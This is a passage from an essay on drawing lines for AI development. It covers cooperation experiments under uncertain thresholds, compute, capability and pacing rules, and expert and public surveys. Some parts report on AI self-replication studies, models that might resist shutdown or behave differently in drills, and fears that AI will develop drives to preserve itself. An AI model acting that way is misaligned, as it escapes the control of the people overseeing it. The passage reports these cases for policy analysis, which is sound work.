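| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who did not know the threshold proposed and pledged more than players who knew it, but gave about half as much. When players knew the threshold, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged, and two groups failed, each because one person gave far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, about four in five players gave less than their pledge. Many of them said afterwards that they had chosen their proposals to encourage others to contribute. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 gave too little to have any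 chance of reaching it. The other four had a chance of between 7 and 20 percent, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, because a player who gives the last missing chip still avoids the whole loss, €15 on average, whatever its exact size. But the experiment tested only losses that were well worth avoiding. A player who gave a fair share of 15 chips paid €6 for them and got €0.75 back, so avoiding disaster was worthwhile at any loss above €5.25, and the smallest possible loss was nearly twice that. In the AI debate, some people expect a catastrophe and others expect no serious harm. Such a disagreement could prevent cooperation even if everyone knew where the threshold was.

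A second experiment looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, kept the average threshold at 150 and varied the range around it. An expensive chip cost its buyer a net €0.95, because the buyer got €0.05 back, so the theoretical breaking point was a range of 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips. The 500 students included the 200 from the earlier experiment who had played for a fixed loss of €15.

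| Threshold | Avoided loss that one more chip is worth to its giver | Average total given | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | €15 for the last missing chip | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 154 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 117 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 113 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |

The six groups in the second row that did not guarantee their escape still had at least a 30 percent chance of it. When the range of possible thresholds doubled from 10 chips to 20, no group had any chance, because the most any group gave was 139 chips, one short of the lowest threshold.

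The groups facing 145 to 155 also lacked a convenient focal point. To be safe they needed 155 chips, which ten people cannot share equally, so some had to give 16 and others 15. They still came close. People can evidently cope with an awkward number when each of them gains by giving. The groups facing 100 to 200 had rounder numbers to choose from, but these did not help them.

### Replications and contrary results

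Other researchers have mostly found the same effect, though often a weaker one. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell had 240 people at an Australian university play in groups of six over ten rounds, so that players could see whether the others were keeping their word. Ninety percent of groups raised $120 when they knew this was the threshold, but only 30 percent raised as much when it could lie anywhere from $0 to $240.

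Halfway through the game, some of these groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range. When the new range was $84 to $156, 40 percent of groups reached $120, compared with 70 percent when it was $108 to $132. With only ten groups in each version, even the rise from 30 to 70 percent could be chance, but the narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Still, only two of the ten groups that received it gave the $132 that would have made them safe, which would have cost each player $22 of their $40.

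The same team, Hurlstone, White and Newell, ran a larger test online, with 750 people in groups of five. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports that uncertainty mattered most when the target was high. To reach a threshold of 150 tokens, players had to give three quarters of what they had. Sixty-four percent of groups did so when they knew the threshold, and 28 percent when they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200. At a lower threshold of 100 tokens, uncertainty made no clear difference to how much people gave. Knowing the threshold was not always enough, since about a third of the groups that knew they needed 150 tokens still fell short.

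People also give more than the theory predicts. A purely selfish player in Magdeburg would have given no chips when the range was wide, but those groups gave 77 chips on average, mostly the cheap ones. In a version with no threshold, groups gave only 49 (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014, *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*). An uncertain threshold therefore produced more restraint than no threshold, though far too little to prevent the disaster.

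The most hopeful results come from people who manage a shared resource for a living. Schill and Rocha (2023), in *Sustaining local commons in the face of uncertain ecological thresholds*, ran a fishing game with small-scale fishers in Colombia. Groups that faced an uncertain threshold tended to leave more fish in the water to avoid a collapse, though the effect weakened or disappeared in some communities and where catches were unequal. Schill and Rocha conclude that uncertainty can sometimes protect a commons. They advise researchers to tell people which thresholds might exist and what crossing them would do, and to focus less on their exact likelihood. Fishing differs from buying poker chips because fish left in the water can breed, so restraint may increase later catches even if no disaster was near. A company that delays an AI model seldom gets such a benefit, since a rival may win its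 customers in the meantime.

### From poker chips to AI

The players in these games were mostly students or online volunteers deciding what to do with a few euros or dollars of their own. Governments have far more at stake. They can also inspect and punish one another, whereas the players in Magdeburg could do neither and could exchange only two numbers each. The experiments therefore probably understate what governments could achieve if they tried.

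In other ways the players had an easier task. The experimenter told them that a threshold existed, what range it lay in and that every value in that range was equally likely, and the computer counted everyone's chips afterwards. Nobody can tell AI developers any of this. AI may have several danger thresholds, or none if its harms build up gradually. Researchers don't agree on which scale to use when looking for a threshold, and there is no common unit for measuring each country's restraint.

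It is hard to say which side of the dividing line AI falls on, because a large enough loss can give players reason to cooperate even when the range is wide. If the players had stood to lose €1,500 each, one more chip would have been worth €15 even with a range of 100, and selfish players would have had reason to give once the others had brought the pot within that range. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may therefore see a trust game where someone who expects moderate harm sees a prisoner's dilemma, even if both are equally unsure where the danger begins. This may partly explain why researchers disagree about which game the AI race is. How much players give up by holding back matters just as much. A government that expects AI to decide the next war will see each month of delay as a major sacrifice, so the range has to be narrower before restraint is worthwhile.

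Better measurement would help only if it reduced the uncertainty enough. In Magdeburg, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions by half, but still no group avoided the catastrophe. AI researchers might likewise learn a lot about where the danger lies without making it in any single developer's interest to stop.

### Why an arbitrary line can work

Parties who cannot find the danger threshold can still agree on a line. Many roads have a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, although a car does not become deadly at 51. The limit works because drivers know it, the police can measure speed, and speeding drivers risk a fine. Schelling made the same point about borders and parallels of latitude in war. Such a line has authority because of how each party expects the other to respond when somebody crosses it, even if the ground is the same on both sides.

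The groups in Magdeburg found that agreeing on a number is not enough. Many players who faced a range of 100 to 200 proposed the safe target of 200, but the proposal did not change anyone's incentives. Suppose nine players each give all 20 of their chips. If the tenth gives only the ten cheap ones, that player saves €10 and forgoes €0.50 in payments from the pot. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 10 percent, which costs the player €1.50 on average. Cheating therefore gains the tenth player €8 on average. A certain fine of more than €8 for anyone who gave fewer than 20 chips would have removed the temptation. It would have worked even though nobody knew where the real threshold lay, because the fine is tied to a line that everyone can see. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties of this kind, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the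 ozone layer.

Such a line also gives a group a reason to stop at step 300 when, as in the self-torturer's case, step 301 feels the same. Step 301 may do no harm in itself, but it would trigger the penalty and leave the others unsure where the next stopping point is.

People can mistake a line they have chosen for a fact of nature. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that people do this with temperature targets, which they confuse with properties of the climate itself. If the public believes disaster begins at the line, and somebody crosses it without visible harm, the limit may look like a mistake. Anyone proposing a line for AI, such as a limit on training compute, would do better to say openly that it is a convention.

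An arbitrary line can also be unfair. Schelling warned that the only limit two sides can settle on may favour one of them, or inconvenience both for no good reason. In AI, a line drawn just above today's best models would preserve their developers' lead, giving competitors a reason to prefer another line or none.

Governments can strengthen or weaken a line through their actions. Schelling thought that even a long discussion of a ban on nuclear tests would help set nuclear weapons apart from other weapons. A government that wanted more freedom to use them could weaken that distinction, for example by using nuclear explosives to move earth on building projects. Similarly, an AI developer could weaken a limit on capability by releasing a model that slightly exceeds it and then pointing out, perhaps correctly, that nothing bad had happened.

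## Drawing lines by computing power, capability and speed

Anyone who wants to draw a line for AI has to choose what to measure. Lawmakers have mostly chosen the computing power used to train a model, while companies base their own safety rules on what the finished model can do. In autumn 2026, the head of Anthropic also began to call for limits on how fast AI may improve.

### Computing power

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may apply the same rules to a smaller model it considers just as capable. California's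 SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. In both states, duties such as publishing a safety framework apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. None of the three laws prohibits training a model above its threshold.

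Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can work it out before training starts. For most language models, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. A company that plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens will use about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so it knows it will cross Europe's threshold but not California's. The owner of the data centre can make its own estimate. If 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips run at 40 percent of their top speed, they reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that capability tends to rise with compute. They recommend compute only as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely, and don't claim that it measures danger.

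The filter becomes less effective over time because researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, so later developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Estimates of this gain range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to Barnett. The table shows how many operations it would later take to match a model that took 10²⁶ at the start.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
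|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

A developer could match a model at California's threshold while staying under Europe's in a little over two years at the slowest rate, or in less than seven months at the fastest. The last figure in the table is about one seven-hundredth of the computing power used to train GPT-3 in 2020, which is a reason to doubt that the fastest rate could last for three years. Progress may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that help large models much more than small ones. If that still holds, a threshold near the frontier becomes outdated quickly, but Barnett's fear, that someone could train a dangerous model on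 a single consumer chip, would take longer to come true than the table suggests.

Developers can also get more out of a model by using more compute when it answers. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates that a developer could cut training compute by about nine tenths by using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which works through problems at length before answering and roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models, on mathematics and programming. By the formula above, pre-training R1's base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Later that year Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Heavy computing during use may still require a large data centre, as Barnett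 points out, so inspectors who monitored data centres could detect it, but a law that counts only training operations would not cover it.

As budgets grow, the same threshold also covers more models that give no reason for concern. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called them shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Part of her evidence is that some small models outperform much larger ones, but a small model can take more compute to train than a larger one. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters,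 on so much text that it took about 7 × 10²³ operations, compared with 4 × 10²³ for BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion parameters. Hooker's objection to fixed numbers is stronger. She wants thresholds that change as the field does, and she wants regulators to combine them with other measures of risk.

A threshold that rises with the largest training run keeps the number of regulated models manageable. Kumar and Manning expect that regulators would have 14 to 16 new models a year to examine if they covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. However, a threshold of this kind cannot limit how large training runs become. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests regulating companies that spend heavily on AI research, whatever the size of any one model. California's revenue test partly does this, but it would miss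 a rich laboratory with nothing to sell.

Heim and Koessler are right about existing laws, because a rough filter is enough when it only triggers an inspection. Hooker's criticism is stronger against a ceiling like the one Barnett favours, above which nobody may train. Governments would have to lower the ceiling whenever efficiency improved, and watch for developers who split a training run among many small clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring starts. He also accepts that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research if they wanted a ceiling to restrain progress for more than a few months. Inspectors would find limits on research far harder to check than limits on chips.

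### Capability

A line based on capability comes closer to what people fear. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" for biology if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have defined similar levels. All three companies promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one.

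No company can directly test whether a model would help beginners make a weapon, since that would mean asking them to make one. Testers use substitutes, such as exam questions, interviews with experts, and trials in which beginners plan harmless steps with and without the model. A model may score poorly only because the testers used it badly, or score well because the test leaves out the hardest part, the laboratory work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. OpenAI did the same for biology two months later with its ChatGPT agent. Both companies chose caution, but their rivals and regulators could not have checked for themselves whether either model had crossed the line.

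Tests of whether AI can do AI research leave just as much room for judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with that conclusion, but not with how Anthropic reached it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and in its summary it had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the less extreme possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

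### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic has a threshold for that possibility in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra explains that under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from, say, more chips. Someone still has to choose a measure of progress and an earlier period for comparison, and decide how much of the difference to credit to AI.

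According to Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

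METR's staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They reported their main result using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The table compares this result with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, using figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

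| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

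The size of the speed-up also depends on what one counts. Suppose better methods and growing computing power each accounted for half of the old rate of progress. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the necessary factor between two and three. In her simple model, where researchers' work and computing for experiments matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. A laboratory whose overall progress has doubled could therefore also say that its researchers' work is ten times as fast, but the policy counts only the doubling.

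Readers cannot check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable motive, but it makes any threshold of this kind hard to check, because the best evidence that a company has found a way to speed up its research is likely to be what its rivals would most like to have.

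On the same day, METR published a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic then announced in an amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

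The word "expect" in the policy made that possible. It lets a company act before a danger arrives, which is the purpose of a warning threshold. It also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without conceding that its August report had been wrong or that its existing models had doubled the pace. Careful readers of the same data could have concluded that the threshold was crossed in July, in November or not yet. If Anthropic had promised a rival that it would stop at this threshold, the rival would have had no way to tell which conclusion was right.

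### Red lines

Some people would rather forbid a few things outright than grade models by level. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for. Governments had not reached an agreement by early December 2026. The call did not include a definitive list, but its organisers suggested several examples, some of which would be much easier to check than others.

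| Suggested prohibition | What an inspector could examine | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AI that passes for a human without disclosing it | Public services, simply by talking to them | Private fraud stays out of sight |
| AI control of nuclear launches | A state's declared procedures | States won't open their command systems |
| Weapons that kill without human control | The weapon and its software | The owner can change the software later |
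| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Cameras, purchases, complaints | The offender is often the state itself |
| Models that help make weapons of mass destruction | Tests before release | Testers must decide how much help is too much |
| Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can attack infrastructure | Tests before release, attacks afterwards | Defenders need the same skills |
| AI that copies or greatly improves itself without permission | Laboratory trials | The result depends on how realistic the trial is |
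| AI that people cannot shut down | Shutdown drills | A model may behave differently in a drill |

Most of these lines become unclear when someone tries to apply them. In December 2024 Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials. Four months later, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which divides self-replication into tasks such as stealing the model's weights, renting computers and passing identity checks. The best models managed many of the tasks, but the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. The Fudan models started on a computer that already held their weights, so whether a model had crossed the line in early 2025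 depended on whether copying a file on its own machine counts as self-replication.

The rule against self-improvement forbids only improvement without human permission, so it doesn't stop companies from using AI to build better AI, because they have given permission.

### Speed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, tries to close this gap by limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. He points out that companies have long used AI for routine jobs such as filtering data, so a rule against every use would make little sense. He wants to prevent the opposite extreme, where each model builds the next without any human intervention or understanding. He proposes to draw a line between the two by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones.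 A government agency could lengthen the wait.

He also proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the law would set capability thresholds and bar companies from training or deploying a model that reached one unless safety and security had improved to match. OpenAI's leaders made a related suggestion the same day. They want evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

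A law that capped the rate of AI progress would need an accepted way to measure it. Suppose the law allowed companies to improve their models at no more than 1.5 times the historical rate. Anthropic would be breaking it according to METR's main estimate, but not according to the estimate that includes other developers' models. Pretraining loss can be measured more precisely, but a company could keep it steady and still improve its models quickly through reinforcement learning.

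Requiring a set number of days of safety testing avoids much of this trouble. annawang (2026) sketches how this could work in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. During training, the developer sends an auditor a hash of the model, a short code computed from its exact weights, so that nobody can later swap in a different version. Staff may use that version only for safety testing until the required number of days has passed. The rule applies once a model is substantially better than the last one *to complete its wait*. If the developer could instead compare each model with the one just before it, a series of small improvements might never trigger the rule, and the developer could make much better models without ever waiting.

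The sketch still leaves the auditor to decide what counts as substantially better. A developer could also call a project safety research even though its results would make the next model more capable.

A 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would have made their work 10 percent faster, they do 60 days' worth of work instead of 66 and catch up after five and a half days with the new model. If it would have doubled their speed, they lose 30 days. These losses add up over successive models. Gould and Bostock (2026) modeled the proposal's effect on AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that it would postpone superintelligence by about four months. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

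The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who built that model, got similar results. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations come from the same model and have wide margins of error. But whatever the details, the delay is short because going without the newest model makes little difference as long as last month's is nearly as good.

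Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with safety and security work exempt. Lifland estimates that even this would delay the same two milestones by two and four weeks if the company kept it up. He thinks it would matter more than Anthropic's decision to postpone the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, which in his model delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical of the wait. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. If six more generations of models separate today's AI from dangerous AI, as he optimistically supposes, the waits would total 84 days.

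Other critics would change the rule. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the clock to start only when the public gets the model. Patel reasons that a developer that doesn't trust its model with the public should trust it even less to build a successor. Lifland would limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, because he expects endless arguments over whether a given model is safe enough. He also wants to pause that research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China, whereas Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and notes that the company asking everyone to slow down is currently ahead.

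A 60-day waiting period stays the same length as algorithms improve, whereas a compute threshold becomes less effective. But as research speeds up, the developer loses more progress with each day of waiting, and the temptation to find exceptions grows. Testers may also need more time, since annawang expects some faults in more capable models to take longer to find.

### Whether a poor line is better than none

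How much a compute threshold's errors matter depends mostly on what happens to a developer who crosses it. If crossing it triggers only a report and some tests, a false alarm costs a company with $500 million in revenue very little. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold leaves the public no worse off than if there were no rule, unless officials take the model's absence from their list as a sign that it is safe. That risk is the best reason to let regulators add models below the threshold, as the European Commission can. If crossing the threshold is forbidden, each false alarm deprives the public of a useful model, and each dangerous model that falls below it weakens the case for making other developers obey.

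A crude rule also gives regulators practice. To apply even a poor threshold, they need to know who is training large models and have auditors with access to the companies. They would need both to enforce a better rule later. In METR's case, the access was more useful than the threshold. Its staff could tell the public that "not yet by a factor of 2" had been too reassuring, even though they could not say exactly when Anthropic had doubled its pace.

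Some reporting rules can be revised to keep them useful. California's Department of Technology must advise each year, starting in 2027, on whether to change the state's definitions, and the European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament. Revising a line is riskier between rivals, because they agree on a number partly because it stays fixed, and each proposal to move it reopens the question of whom it favours. Governments could agree in advance on a schedule for lowering a compute ceiling, but estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from 3 to 60 times, so they would have to guess how fast to lower it.

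## Weak agreement that control is needed

Governments will argue about where to set a limit on AI only if enough of them want one. Whether they do depends on separate judgments that the danger is serious, that it is near, and that control would help. A researcher may believe that AI could kill everyone and still oppose a limit because she expects a less careful rival to ignore it. An illustrator may find talk of extinction silly and still want strict limits to protect his income. The number of people who worry about AI is therefore a poor guide to how many would support any particular rule.

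### What AI researchers think

In the newest survey of AI researchers, reported in November 2026, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

Half a year earlier, 57.5 percent of experts surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders answered in April and May. These experts were much less sure how soon the largest changes would come. They considered a system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming such a system arrives this century, the typical expert expected it by 2050, with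 a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2039 and the same chance of it coming after 2065.

Researchers can agree that a risk is severe and still disagree about how to control it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Yet the group split over whether regulators should set red lines, and some thought that certain remedies would be worse than the problem. Almost all of them favoured transparency. The 25 participants, out of 182 people invited, can't represent the profession. But many of them had published on this subject, so if shared worry led to agreement on policy, we would expect to see that agreement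 among them.

The oldest and most detailed of these surveys is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at six leading venues. Fifty-eight percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, and 70 percent wanted society to give more priority to safety research. Some respondents also chose the global rate of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected every project equally.

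| Preferred rate of AI progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Even though the question removed the fear that rivals would carry on while others slowed down, only 35 percent preferred a slower pace, while 39 percent preferred a faster one. Many researchers evidently thought that AI might end in disaster but that slowing it down wouldn't help, or would mean giving up too much.

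The majority that Sandle reports suggests that opinion has moved since then, possibly because of three years of rapid progress. But wanting to slow the frontier is not quite the same as wanting slower progress everywhere, so the change may be smaller than the difference between the two figures.

### How the question changes the answer

Grace and colleagues worded the question about extinction in several ways, gave each wording to a different random group, and asked everyone a more general question about how advanced AI would turn out. The answers to these questions differed.

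| What the researchers estimated | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people fail to control AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first row, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcomes, as one of five kinds of outcome adding up to 100% | 5% | 38% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median answer for loss of control was twice as high, probably because naming a particular cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

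Other prompts lower the estimates. Karger and colleagues told people that the chance of dying from lightning is 1 in 300,000, then asked for their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who saw the ordinary question. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey by the group that runs it, points out that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that people who meant one in a million would more naturally have entered 0 or 1 percent than 5. Those are fair points, but they don't show that people who answered 5 percent had thought carefully about the number.

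Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey by a team at University College London, which asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, 3.4 percent named existential risk and another 4 percent named the alignment or control of AI. Malicious use came first, with 10.6 percent. Karanam takes the results as a corrective to headlines about extinction, and they do count against the idea that researchers think of little else. But the two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about fraud, which is happening already.

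Low response rates are another reason for doubt. About 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. If 58 percent of those saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, they made up about 9 percent of everyone invited. The true share could in principle be anywhere from 9 percent, if everyone who didn't respond disagreed, to 94 percent, if they all agreed.

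Neither extreme is plausible. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, the organisers paid people to take part, and 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of advanced AI also gave a median 5 percent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, so people already worried about AI can't have produced that result. Some sceptics did stay away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took a doomer's perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The London survey may have a larger problem of this kind, since AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4 percent.

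Surveying people who chose to attend an event can greatly distort the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard a question very close to the one in the table's first row. Before the event, their average answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers.

People use such figures in arguments about policy. Roussel and colleagues cite the researcher survey to support an assumption in their model of a race to superintelligence, that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Karger and colleagues also questioned superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent. That figure covers only extinction, so it isn't directly comparable to the 15 percent, but a government that started from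 it would find racing far more attractive.

### What the experts disagree about

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these numbers. He surveyed 111 experts, a tenth of those he emailed, and found that their opinions tended to cluster. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, people could always turn off a system that misbehaved, and talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw advanced AI as something closer to a new species, which would develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

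Academics and safety researchers differed sharply on whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3. Safety researchers were also more inclined to believe that existing methods can produce AI better than the best human scientists, so they tended to see the danger as more serious and nearer. However, the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

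Seventy-seven percent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Because the shares total 120 percent, at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that colleagues should take a danger seriously and that the loudest warnings go too far. But both advocates and opponents of strict limits could count that person as an ally.

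Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about safety research. Only 21 percent of his sample had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. He concludes that explaining the basic concepts should come first. That might help, but the worry could also come before the knowledge, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, by contrast, 55 percent of researchers said that concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

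Experts' views also seem to depend on where they work. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers that automated research would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers see unreleased models, so they may know things academics don't. But they also work among people who joined because they expected AI to transform the world. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the difference comes from what company researchers know or from who chooses to work there, which is one reason a vote among experts doesn't settle the matter for governments.

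### What the public wants

The public is less optimistic about AI than experts are. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (November 2026) found that 10 percent of the public and 33 percent of practitioners took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 17 percent of the public and 56 percent of experts were positive.

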